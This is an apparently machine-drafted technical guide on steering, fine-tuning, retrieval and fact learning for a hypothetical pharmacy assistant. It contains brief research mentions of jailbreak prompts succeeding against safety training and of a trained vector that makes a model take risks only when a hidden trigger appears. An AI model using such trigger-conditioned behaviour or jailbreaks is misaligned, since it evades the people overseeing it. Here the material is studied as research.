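The learned method in the table, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), trains a small module to imitate what a prompt does to the internal numbers, with a different strength for each token. It had the largest effect of the five methods, but it reduced relevance more than four times as much as the prompt did. The figures for mean-difference steering may be slightly unfair, because Yang and colleagues steered at layer 20, the worse of the two layers that Wu and colleagues tried on this model. The full fine-tuning row is an extreme case, because every training answer contained the target concept.

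A fixed template prompt did clearly worse than one written for the concept (a gain of 0.77 and a relevance loss of 0.30), so several wordings are worth trying before giving up on prompts.

A prompt needs no training, but it takes up space in every request. Steering needs a few hundred runs of the model and access to its internal activations, which rules out most models that companies offer only as a service. An adapter needs a training run and usually more examples than steering. Yang and colleagues found that mean-difference steering kept much of its effect when they cut the data to a few examples. LoRA started with a far larger effect but lost more of it.

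### Why steering works on some inputs and fails on others

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had the intended effect on average, but the results varied widely between inputs, and steering often pushed the model in the opposite direction. An assistant steered towards brevity might therefore give some patients longer answers than it would without steering.

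Braun and colleagues also found that steering worked better when the differences between paired contrasting examples pointed in similar directions, and when the two groups of examples separated cleanly. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), found that behaviours whose differences pointed in dissimilar directions stayed unreliable to steer, whichever type of prompt produced the examples. This is probably because no single straight line represents these behaviours well.

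A large gap between the groups doesn't by itself mean that steering will work well. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.045) between the size of the gap and how well steering worked. The staff should pay more attention to whether the 100 differences agree than to how big their average is.

*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorted failed cases by the model's internal activations. The most common type made up 30 to 90 percent of failures, depending on the group of tasks. In these cases, the prompt's activations lay on the wrong side of the steering direction. The paper concludes that the model did not encode the concept for that prompt. The model may instead have encoded the opposite, which stronger steering could perhaps overcome. In another 10 to 27 percent of failures, the model was so sensitive to small disturbances that steering had almost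 no useful effect.

### How far ordinary fine-tuning does the same thing

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, but it may only slightly adjust something the model could already do. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2024) made an early case for this using toy models in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. In one task, they took a model that could already count how often one letter appeared in a string and fine-tuned it to count another letter. The two counts always differed by the same amount in the fine-tuning data, so the model could answer every example correctly by counting the old letter and adding a constant.

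Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuned models tended to learn a small transformation, which they call a wrapper, and to keep the old ability underneath. A linear probe could still read the old answer. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training for a few steps on the original kind of data, restored the old behaviour. Jain and colleagues saw similar effects in small models trained on simple children's stories. These results fit those of Huang and colleagues, who saw trained-away behaviour return quickly in larger models.

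But Jain and colleagues chose tasks for which the model already had a relevant ability, and deliberately put shortcuts into the data. Their result shows what fine-tuning does when adjusting an existing ability is enough, but leaves open whether fine-tuning can do more in other cases.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found something close to a wrapper in a real model, Gemma 3 12B, though on artificial tasks. In one task, they trained an adapter in a single layer to make the model choose safe options or risky ones. They recorded what the adapter added to the model's internal numbers on a training example and on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The additions lay along almost the same line in both, so the adapter was behaving like a steering vector, whatever the text was about. A single vector trained in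 place of the adapter worked as well or better on most of the tasks. For the model trained to choose safely, the words most closely associated with the vector included "cautious" and "lowering".

A constant vector can also produce behaviour that depends on the prompt. Wang and colleagues trained one that made the model take risks only when the prompt contained a trigger, even though they added the vector every time. They suggest, with only preliminary evidence, that the vector makes the model attend to the trigger when it is present. A constant vector might therefore be enough to teach a model to use a known skill only under certain conditions.

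Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, studied released open models on ordinary prompts. Each layer of a language model adds something to a running list of internal numbers. They ask what the base model's layer would have added to the same list, and call the rest the fine-tuning part. They add up both parts over all layers at the last token and compute

TuCo = size of fine-tuning part / (size of pretraining part + size of fine-tuning part)

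If the two sizes are 1 and 9, TuCo is 0.1. TuCo was lower on web text than on chat prompts, as one would expect, and lower when prompts designed to get around safety training succeeded than when they failed.

Changing the size of the fine-tuning part also changes the model's behaviour. When Nuti and colleagues made this part 25 percent larger in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24 percent. Adjusting its size improved scores on some knowledge tests by up to 5 percent. This looks very much like steering with a vector that changes from prompt to prompt. However, any fine-tuned model can be split exactly into these two parts, including one that has learned thousands of new facts, so the split does not show whether the fine-tuning part contains anything new.

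The layer-wise study by Zhao and colleagues also used real models, and its evidence is mixed. They swapped blocks of layers between the base and fine-tuned versions of a 13-billion-weight model. This changed scores on a broad knowledge test by only 0.001 to 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which suggests that the fine-tuning left general knowledge almost untouched. The researchers propose that new knowledge is stored in the middle layers, but such small differences are weak evidence for this. When they put adapters in only the last fifth of a 1-billion-weight model's layers, it solved 13.5 percent of school mathematics problems, against 19 percent with adapters in every layer. If a wrapper near the output were enough to improve at mathematics, adapters in the last layers should have done better.

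Reweighting works only if the model already represents the quality in a usable form. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) took copies of the model Crystal saved at different points in its training and gave each a little instruction tuning. Steering towards anger had no noticeable effect until about 68 percent of the way through training, when its effect rose sharply. Yet earlier copies could already write angry text when prompted. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, which also gave weaker results. So a model can have a concept for some time before steering along a single direction can control it.

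### How much one vector can hold

Counting gives a firm limit on steering. Suppose someone wants a model to learn 10,000 arbitrary facts, each with 1,000 equally likely answers. The information needed is

10,000 × log₂ 1,000 ≈ 99,700 bits

A vector of 5,120 numbers, a typical width for a model of about 13 billion weights, stored at 16 bits per number, holds

5,120 × 16 = 81,920 bits

There are therefore about 2^99,700 possible sets of answers but at most 2^81,920 different vectors. Each vector gives the model one fixed set of answers, so almost every possible set has no vector that produces it, and better training can't change that.

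The argument relies on several assumptions. The answers must be random and independent of each other, so that they contain no pattern that would make them shorter to store and pretraining provides no clues to them. The same vector must serve every question. The weights, layer, strength and wording of the questions must be fixed before anyone draws the facts, or they could carry some of the information. Every answer must also be right. If mistakes are allowed, the same kind of count rules out only an average accuracy above about 88 percent. The real limit is probably far lower, because many possible vectors would produce gibberish or the same answers as other vectors.

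Real facts are also less arbitrary than this. A pharmacist could guess the doses of many new drugs from the doses of similar drugs, and so could a model, which would reduce the number of bits needed.

Within this limit, fine-tuning can still teach a small amount. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the distances and directions between cities and an unnamed place with a code name like "City 12345". Adding a single vector wherever the code name appeared let the model identify the real city and answer questions about it. The link between the code name and the city was new, but the model's information about the city came from pretraining. The training therefore elicited existing knowledge and taught only the few bits needed to pick out one city.

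The limit also does not apply to adapters in general. An adapter with a million weights could absorb ten times the information that the 10,000 facts require, according to the rough limit that Donoway and colleagues observed for teaching.

### Signs that reweighting isn't enough

Raising the steering strength is an easy way to test whether steering can produce the wanted change. If it can, there should be a range of strengths in which the wanted quality increases and the text stays usable. If it can't, the text will become unusable first. Xu and colleagues saw the second outcome with goals that required exact wording. At high strengths, the answers became less fluent and less relevant, and most still lacked the required wording.

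The pharmacy staff might build a direction from prompts about a newly approved drug and prompts about older ones. Pushing the model harder along that direction would probably produce more text in the style of a drug reference, perhaps with an invented dose. For the multi-step dosing problems, a direction for careful reasoning might produce longer, more careful-sounding working with the same wrong answers. The staff should therefore plot the share of correct answers against the strength of the push, because a judge's rating of how careful the answers sound could rise even if that share stays flat.

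However, steering can fail even when the model has the necessary knowledge. Bas and Novak tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer as public figures such as Marie Curie. Steering scored 51.4 out of 100, while a one-line prompt scored 89.1. On personality traits, steering scored slightly higher than prompting, at 90.8 to 87.9. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift dispositions but can't supply knowledge. But the prompt's score on public figures shows that the model already had the knowledge and steering failed to bring it out. Missing information becomes the likely explanation only when the three checks also fail, and then the model needs training that supplies it.

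### Making the pharmacy assistant briefer

Brevity is a broad quality that any assistant already represents, so all three methods have a good chance of producing it. The evidence from Xu and colleagues is encouraging, but it concerns text that became wordier, and Bas and Novak mention earlier findings that steering can be easier in one direction than in the other. A prompt is better suited to a precise rule, such as a 60-word limit or a fixed order of dose, timing and warnings.

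The staff should try a prompt first, and measure more than length. An answer that leaves out a warning about alcohol is shorter, so it would score better on word count alone. They could take 100 real questions, list what a safe answer to each must contain, and count both the words and the missing items. If they then try steering, they should stop raising the strength as soon as items begin to disappear. If some patients write in Spanish, the staff need to repeat the check in Spanish, because the side effects became much worse in other languages in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

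An adapter makes sense if the instruction takes up too much space or the assistant drifts back to long answers. The type of training may matter. *Behavioral Reprogramming of Open-Weights Models* (2026) reports that models with adapters trained only on example answers stayed verbose, and that training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers removed the padding. The comparison is qualitative and limited in scope, but the explanation is plausible. A short example teaches the model to reproduce that text, while a pair also marks the long version as worse. The two answers in each pair should contain the same medical content and differ only in padding, because if the shorter one also lacks a warning, training will favour omitting warnings.

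## Adding facts, and what happens to the facts already there

Fine-tuning can store new facts in a model's weights, but it often makes the model worse at recalling facts it already had. A hospital pharmacy might train its assistant on the doses of newly approved drugs and then find that it gets the doses of some older drugs wrong. Researchers have measured this damage and found ways to reduce it. The pharmacy could instead leave the weights unchanged and have the system look up each dose and add it to the prompt.

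### Testing whether a model knows a fact

A single question is a poor test of whether a model knows a fact, because the answer can depend on chance and on the rest of the prompt. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, therefore asked a model from Google's PaLM 2 family each question many times. They put four worked examples before the question and used ten different sets of examples. With each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and also drew 16 answers at random. They then sorted the facts into four groups:

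| Group | Most probable answer | Random answers | Example question | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Right every time | Not needed | Who founded Science of Mind? | 24% |
| Maybe known | Right sometimes | Not needed | What is the capital of Toledo District? | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Right sometimes | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | Where is Benedict located? | 36% |

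The "unknown" label can be wrong, because even 160 random draws can miss an answer that the model gives only rarely. Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. Many drugs come in doses of 5 or 10 milligrams, so a model could guess the right dose of a drug it has never encountered. The pharmacy staff could also ask about invented drug names to see which doses the assistant tends to guess.

Facts that a model partly knows are much easier to teach than facts it lacks. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) trained an adapter for Llama 3.1 8B on the code numbers of 800 medical terms, such as HP:0001251 for ataxia. Before training, they drew 50 random answers for each term. The model took an average of 2.9 epochs (passes through the training data) to learn a code if at least one of those answers was right, and 11.4 if none was. After 20 epochs it had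 learned 98.4 percent of the codes it partly knew and 69.7 percent of the others. It also learned faster when a term had many entries in disease databases, but partial knowledge still mattered after the researchers allowed for this. A high score after a few epochs may therefore mean that the training mostly strengthened facts the model already had.

### The damage to existing facts

Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned their model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones slowly, and they did little harm until it had learned them. After that, its accuracy on test questions fell roughly in a straight line:

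accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training set is known and half is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of about 40.6 percent once the model has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones. The predicted accuracy falls to 36.4 percent once the model has learned the unknown facts too.

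The effect was much larger when the researchers trained on unknown facts alone. The model answered 95.6 percent of highly known test questions correctly when they stopped training early, but 55.8 percent when they continued until it had learned the whole training set.

Gekhman and colleagues recommended stopping training early or removing the unknown facts from the data. Both remedies work by keeping the model from learning the new facts, so neither helps a pharmacy that wants to add them.

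In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues looked for a way to add facts without this damage. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion weights on 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, such as which country a place is in or what language a book is in. They kept other highly known facts out of training to measure forgetting.

The model learned the question-and-answer format within one or two epochs, and its accuracy on the held-out facts peaked at 93 percent. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts, and stopped falling once it had learned them. When the researchers trained on known facts alone, accuracy stayed at about 96 percent, so the new facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning in general. In two larger models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy ended 11 to 12 points lower with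 the new facts than without them.

Accuracy fell more on facts that a model only partly knew. Llama's accuracy on these "maybe-known" facts fell from about 63 to 45 percent. This is worrying for a pharmacy, because an assistant probably has only partial knowledge of rarely used drugs, which staff are least likely to know by heart.

### Training only part of the model

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier words, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained one part of the 1.5-billion-weight model at a time and kept the rest fixed:

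| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in the training set | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, with no new facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Attention-only training taught the model the format but almost none of the new facts, so it would not work for adding facts about drugs. It would suit a change such as making the assistant briefer, especially if the example answers contain facts the model doesn't know.

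How much a model forgets seems to depend less on which weights are trained than on how many new facts they let the model learn. When Kaplan and colleagues trained only some of the feed-forward weights, the model learned 24.2 percent of the new facts and kept 88.3 percent accuracy on the old ones, a result between the two extremes. In discussing the 7- and 8-billion-weight models, they also report that training the whole attention part was not restrictive enough to prevent forgetting, so they had to train just one of its weight matrices. Anyone using this method on a larger model should therefore check that it still blocks new facts.

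### Self-distillation

Self-distillation lets a model learn new facts while penalising other changes to its answers. Kaplan and colleagues first trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the format, and saved a frozen copy. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together, using this loss:

loss = −log p(right answer) + λ × KL(frozen copy ‖ model in training)

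KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero when they are identical. λ is the strength of the penalty and is set to 1.

One might expect this penalty to block the new facts, since the frozen copy doesn't have them. A small example shows why it need not. Suppose the frozen copy gives Italy 60 percent, Spain 30 percent and Greece 10 percent as the country of an unfamiliar town, and the training example gives Greece. Ordinary training aims for 100 percent Greece. With λ = 1, the total loss is lowest halfway between that target and the frozen copy's probabilities, at 55 percent for Greece, 30 for Italy and 15 for Spain. Greece becomes the top answer, but Italy is still twice as likely as Spain. (Kaplan and colleagues also sharpen both sets of probabilities before comparing them, which changes the exact figures.)

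With self-distillation, accuracy on the held-out facts ended about 2 points below its peak, compared with 15 points in ordinary training. The model still learned 93.4 percent of the new facts. One possible drawback, as the example suggests, is that the right answer may have only a little over half the probability. An assistant that picks its answers partly at random could then give a wrong dose quite often, and a test that scores only the most probable answer would not detect this.

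Limiting changes to the weights preserved the held-out facts less well than self-distillation did. Accuracy on those facts was at best 83.4 percent with LoRA adapters and 80.9 percent with a penalty on moving the weights, against 90.8 percent with self-distillation. An adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but it evidently does little to protect the facts in them while it is switched on.

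Kaplan and colleagues also trained on 15,000 examples of general instructions, in which new facts appear only incidentally. Accuracy on known facts fell 7.4 points from its peak with ordinary training, 1.7 with self-distillation and 0.9 with attention-only training. On 200 instructions, a judge model rated answer quality about the same for ordinary training and self-distillation, and slightly lower for attention-only training.

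### Why learning one fact disturbs another

Kaplan and colleagues tested three explanations for the forgetting:

- **Habit.** Every training example gives a confident answer, even on subjects the model knows nothing about, so the model may learn to answer regardless of what it knows.
- **Capacity.** The model may run out of room, so that new facts push out old ones.
- **Interference.** The model represents similar names with similar patterns of numbers, so a change made for one name may also affect others.

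To separate these explanations, the researchers invented places and assigned each one to a real country. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both kinds required the model to give confident answers about unfamiliar places, and both needed about the same amount of storage. They should therefore have done similar damage if habit or capacity caused the forgetting, but the realistic names should have done much more if interference was the cause.

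The model learned all the invented facts in both cases. With a million of them, the realistic names cut accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points, while the random identifiers cut it by at most 4. The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of a realistic name with random ones. With 10,000 facts, the losses were 10.3 points for realistic names, 7.2 and 3.8 for the intermediate ones, and 2.1 for random identifiers. The losses were larger for the kinds of names whose representations in the model before training were more similar to those of real cities.

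Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as a memory that links a representation of each subject to an answer. In simplified form, one training step on a new fact changes the scores for an old one by

change ≈ learning rate × push towards the new answer × overlap

where the overlap measures how similar the two subjects' representations are. If the overlap between Bergadena and Milan is 0.7, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also raises Greece's score for Milan, by 0.7 times as much. One such step is harmless, but after thousands of them Greece may overtake Italy. The account predicts the order of the losses better than their size. The measured similarity to real cities was 0.71 for realistic names and still 0.45 for random identifiers, a much smaller difference than the difference in damage.

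This is good evidence that a general habit of answering isn't the main cause, but a narrower habit, such as guessing whenever a name looks like a city, could still contribute. Fine-tuning can make a model answer when it shouldn't. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained small adapters for Llama 3.1 8B on between 1 and 3,000 new facts. The original model declined to answer 3,189 of about 21,000 questions. After training on one new fact it declined 758, and after training on ten it declined none. The model trained on ten facts also answered with the French town of Alençon 9,393 times in about 210,000 attempts.

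In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found another change that may contribute. They used invented biographies, some of which they had taught the model beforehand. Learning new facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name in a question, so it relied more on the surrounding words. The errors then spread to questions with similar wording.

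The damage was worst when all the training examples for one type of fact, such as where a person went to university, were new. This cut accuracy on known facts of that type by more than half. Keeping some known facts of the same type in the data reduced the harm, and adding a few known facts near the end of training repaired much of it. A pharmacy that trains a model on new doses should therefore also include doses of familiar drugs, some of them at the end. But this probably won't be enough, because half of Kaplan's training examples were known facts and the model still forgot.

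### How much a model can store

A pharmacy adding facts to a model is unlikely to run out of storage capacity. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured storage by training adapters on random sequences of 64 tokens, with each token drawn from 2,048 possibilities. A sequence contains 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits and no pattern, so a model can predict it better than chance only by memorising it. Adapters on a very small model stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight, and full fine-tuning stored about 3.95.

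The same study found that adapters on the feed-forward part stored about 1.5 times as much as adapters of similar size on the attention part. In a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, they stored more than four times as much. This is consistent with the result that models learn few facts when only the attention part is trained.

At 2 bits per weight, an adapter with a million weights can hold 2 million bits. A thousand facts about new drugs, at perhaps 20 bits each, would take up 1 percent of that. Even Kaplan's million invented places needed less than 8 million bits, because choosing among about 200 countries takes fewer than 8 bits. A model with 1.5 billion weights would have room for 3 billion bits at the same rate, although pretraining must already have used some of it.

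These figures are upper limits for long training on material that a model only has to repeat. Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* that adapters of a fixed size became less accurate as they were trained on more phone numbers or altered facts, and that smaller adapters failed sooner. Adapters trained on questions and answers about recent scientific papers also did better than adapters trained on the papers' text.

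### How many examples to use

More training examples can make recall worse. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, fine-tuned five Llama models for one epoch on sets of factual questions of different sizes. Accuracy on other factual questions peaked at 240 training examples, then fell, most steeply when the training facts were unknown to the model. With 1,920 unknown facts, Llama 3 8B scored 8.9 points lower than with 240 unknown facts, and 12.1 points lower than with 1,920 facts it knew moderately well.

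The 240 examples were enough to teach the model how to answer such questions from memory. They are little evidence of how many examples it takes to teach new facts, since the test questions covered facts outside the training set. Much of the training apparently did nothing useful for recall, because Ye and colleagues could undo up to 90 percent of the weight changes without lowering accuracy, and doing so sometimes raised it.

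A model can also fail to learn some of its training examples. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) turned the examples from ten training sets into multiple-choice questions and tested fine-tuned models on them. Even after the training loss levelled off, the models consistently failed on about 15 percent of the questions. The researchers identify several causes, including missing background knowledge and conflicts with what the model learned in pretraining. The pharmacy should therefore test every dose it tried to teach, because an average score could hide a drug the assistant never learned.

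### Commercial fine-tuning services

Companies often fine-tune a model through its developer's service, which gives them few settings to adjust. *FineTuneBench* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested such services from OpenAI and Google on recent news, invented people, and changes to medical guidelines and programming code. In one medical example, very similar to the pharmacy's problem, US regulators had lowered the minimum age for pitolisant, a narcolepsy drug, from 18 to 6.

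The OpenAI models could repeat the new facts almost perfectly after 30 epochs, but often failed when the researchers changed the question. Across all five models, accuracy on changed questions averaged 37 percent for new facts and 19 percent for updated ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 models struggled even to memorise the training answers. These models are old, so their scores are a poor guide to current services. Testing with changed questions is still useful, because near-perfect answers to the training questions would have hidden most of the failures. Testing whether a model can reason with a fact it has memorised would be more demanding still.

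### Supplying the facts in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) keeps the facts outside the model, in a collection of documents. The system searches the collection for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the default for companies whose models must answer questions about documents outside their training data. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) points out that knowledge in a model's weights is expensive to update and hard to trace to a source. With RAG, for example, a pharmacist can correct a dose by editing one entry in the collection, and the assistant can show which entry it used.

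Back and colleagues compared adapters with text in the prompt, using questions about long documents from a test called QuALITY. These are the percentages of right answers for their two largest models:

| How the model got the information | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No access to the document | 32.0 | 26.1 |
| One adapter | 42.4 | 44.1 |
| Retrieved passages in the prompt | 63.8 | 64.5 |
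| Whole document in the prompt | 70.2 | 72.9 |
| Whole document plus three merged adapters | 69.2 | 76.3 |

Retrieval beat the single adapter by about 20 points in both models. The smallest model tested, with a billion weights, did slightly better with the adapter, but all its scores were low. Combining adapters with the whole document helped Qwen but not Llama. Adapters save time when users ask many questions about the same material, because the model doesn't have to process the document for every question.

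Comparisons like this can overstate the benefit of fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) notes that supervised fine-tuning may raise a score by teaching the answer format as well as the facts. A fair test would compare the trained model with one that learned the same format from known facts, as Kaplan and colleagues did.

Retrieval can also fail. If the search returns the wrong passage, the model will quote it, so a search that confuses two similar drug names could produce a dangerous answer that cites a real source. Wu, Wu and Zou also cite earlier evidence that models don't reliably follow the text in the prompt when it conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. An assistant that learned the old age limit for pitolisant might repeat it even when the prompt contains the new one.

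### Keeping training answers within what the model knows

If the new facts come from retrieval, fine-tuning examples need not contain them, and there is some evidence that they shouldn't. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compared four ways of rewriting a set of 3,468 general instructions and answers to stay closer to what the base model knows:

- **FLAME** replaces answers to factual questions with the base model's own answers.
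- **UNIT** removes claims to which the base model gives a low probability.
- **Evidence Rewrite** starts from the base model's answers and keeps only the claims that Wikipedia supports.
- **Recall Rewrite** asks the base model five questions about each claim in the original answer, twice each, and removes claims that it can't recall consistently.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model on each version and asked each resulting model for biographies of 500 people. The last column comes from a separate test covering a wider range of subjects.

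| Training data | Claims with support, biographies | Number of supported claims | Refusals | Claims with support, wider test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 | 76.6% |
| FLAME | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 | 73.0% |
| UNIT | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 | 81.2% |
| Evidence Rewrite | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 | 80.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 | 84.2% |

FLAME didn't help, probably because training on the base model's own answers reinforces the errors in them. Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable answers but refused half the requests. The biographies it did write had about 10 supported claims each, the same as those from the model trained on the original answers, and about 8 unsupported claims instead of 18. Some of that improvement must come from declining to write about the most obscure people. UNIT looks like the better compromise for a user who wants an answer every time,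 since it raised the share of claims that were supported and lost almost no supported claims.

Becker and colleagues then varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. Each version of the training data had the same 1,777 prompts with answers and 302 with refusals. When the answers contained only known claims, the model refused to write 214 of the 500 biographies, and 51.8 percent of its claims had support. When half the claims were unknown, it refused 13, and support fell to 39.5 percent. When all the claims were unknown, it refused 4, and support was little changed at 39.1 percent.

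The refusal examples therefore had little effect unless the other answers contained only what the model knew. A plausible reason is that a model can't learn when to refuse if it is also trained to answer questions beyond its knowledge. The result also suggests that removing only some of the unknown claims may achieve little, though the experiment covered only one base model and one dataset.

### The new drugs

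The pharmacy should supply information about the new drugs through retrieval. Doses have to be exact, they change, and a pharmacist needs to see where an answer came from. Training is also risky here because drugs in the same class often have similar names, such as sitagliptin and linagliptin. If interference works for drugs as it did for places, training the assistant on a new drug would do the most damage to its knowledge of older drugs in the same class.

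Fine-tuning could still teach the assistant how to use the entries. Training examples would include an official drug entry in the prompt and an answer based on it. Some should instead contain no entry, or an entry for a similar-sounding drug, with an answer saying that the assistant can't find the dose. None of these answers would require the assistant to recall an unfamiliar dose. The staff should include cases such as pitolisant, where the entry contradicts what the model probably learned in pretraining.

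If the assistant has to run somewhere without access to a database, the staff may have to train the facts into it. Self-distillation has worked best so far, and the training data should include doses of older drugs from the same classes. Training on twenty drugs would probably cause less forgetting than training on Kaplan's 8,000 facts did, but Pletenev's model stopped declining to answer after training on only ten facts.

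Before training, the staff should set aside questions about older drugs, including some that the assistant answers correctly only sometimes. After training, they should ask those questions again, along with reworded questions about every new drug and questions about drugs that don't exist. An assistant that confidently gives doses for invented drugs isn't safe to use without a lookup, even if it gets every new drug right.

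## Getting a model to reason with the facts it was taught

A language model can recite a fact from its fine-tuning data and still be unable to use it. Suppose the pharmacy trains its assistant on two new facts: drug A blocks a certain liver enzyme, and that enzyme breaks down drug B. The assistant may answer a question about either fact correctly, yet give no warning when a doctor prescribes both drugs to the same patient. Researchers have found this gap even in models that recall almost every fact in their training data. Training on thousands of varied documents that take the fact for granted often narrows the gap, but this works badly for claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world.

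### The reversal curse

An early sign of the problem was that models couldn't reverse a fact they had learned. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented people, some with the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". On these, the largest model supplied the right name 96.7 percent of the time when given the description, but the right description only 0.1 percent of the time when given the name. For facts taught with the name first, accuracy was 50 percent in the trained order and zero in reverse, where the model gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

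The researchers tried several model sizes, 30 paraphrases of each fact, and extra facts that appeared in both orders, but none of this helped. The models could easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so they didn't lack the logic.

Berglund and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but when given those parents, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. This result is more tentative, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training data.

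Not every sentence has a valid reverse. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a test made by swapping a sentence's two halves can reward a model for a faulty inference instead of measuring an ability. For example, metformin is a treatment for type 2 diabetes, but it isn't the only right answer to "What treats type 2 diabetes?"

Later work found several ways to reduce the problem. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions.

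Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, showed the model each fact twice in a row, with some words blanked out the first time. To predict the complete version, the model sometimes had to work out the earlier name in the fact from the later one. Gemma 3 4B then correctly answered 45 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities, compared with almost none after ordinary training. When the researchers never blanked out the earlier name, accuracy fell to zero. The model evidently has to practise producing a name before it can give that name as an answer.

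Even the successful training may not have produced a single fact that works in both directions. The model's representation of a fact stayed far from that of its reverse. Given the difference between two representations, a linear probe couldn't tell whether they belonged to a fact and its reverse or to two unrelated facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the model probably stores the two directions separately, although their probe could have missed a more complicated link.

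A simpler fix is harder to reconcile with the need for practice in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) added sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about whom Alice married. A model with a billion weights then answered up to 50 percent of reversed questions, compared with almost none without the added sentences.

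Ma and colleagues prove that this works in a one-layer model. Its weights form a table with a score for every pair of input and output names. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" raises the score for Bob when Alice is the input, but leaves the scores for all possible wives equal when Bob is the input. The extra sentences also require Alice to lead to Alice and Bob to Bob. Training tends towards the simplest table that fits all the examples, and in that table Bob also leads to Alice. The proof assumes that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite representations. This is at best roughly true in a real model, which may be one reason why half the answers were still wrong.

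For the pharmacy, the safest course is to write training examples in every direction staff will ask about. If they will ask which drugs suit patients with a certain condition, the examples should include questions that start from the condition.

### Recalling two facts without combining them

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao et al., 2026) studied questions that need two taught facts. One pair of training examples taught a model that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question was which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo. Before training, the base models could answer less than 5 percent of questions about the individual biomedical facts, so nearly all the facts were new to them.

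After training, Qwen2.5 7B recalled 99.6 percent of the facts. If it could combine them freely, it would have answered about 99 percent of the chained questions (0.996 × 0.996 ≈ 0.99), but it answered only 12.4 percent. Llama 3.1 8B answered 18.2 percent, and both models scored below 8 percent on facts about academic papers. Dai and colleagues call this the knowing–using gap and found that it tended to widen as they taught the models more facts.

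The gap was smaller when a question asked for what two facts had in common, such as a protein that carries two given drugs. Qwen2.5 7B answered 77.4 percent of these questions correctly. They are easier because the answer is usually the same word the model learned to give for each drug separately.

To find out whether the missing information was somewhere in the model, the researchers used a procedure they call self-patching:

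1. Run the chained question through the fine-tuned model and record its internal numbers at the name in the question, at one layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at a different layer replace the numbers at that name with the recorded ones.
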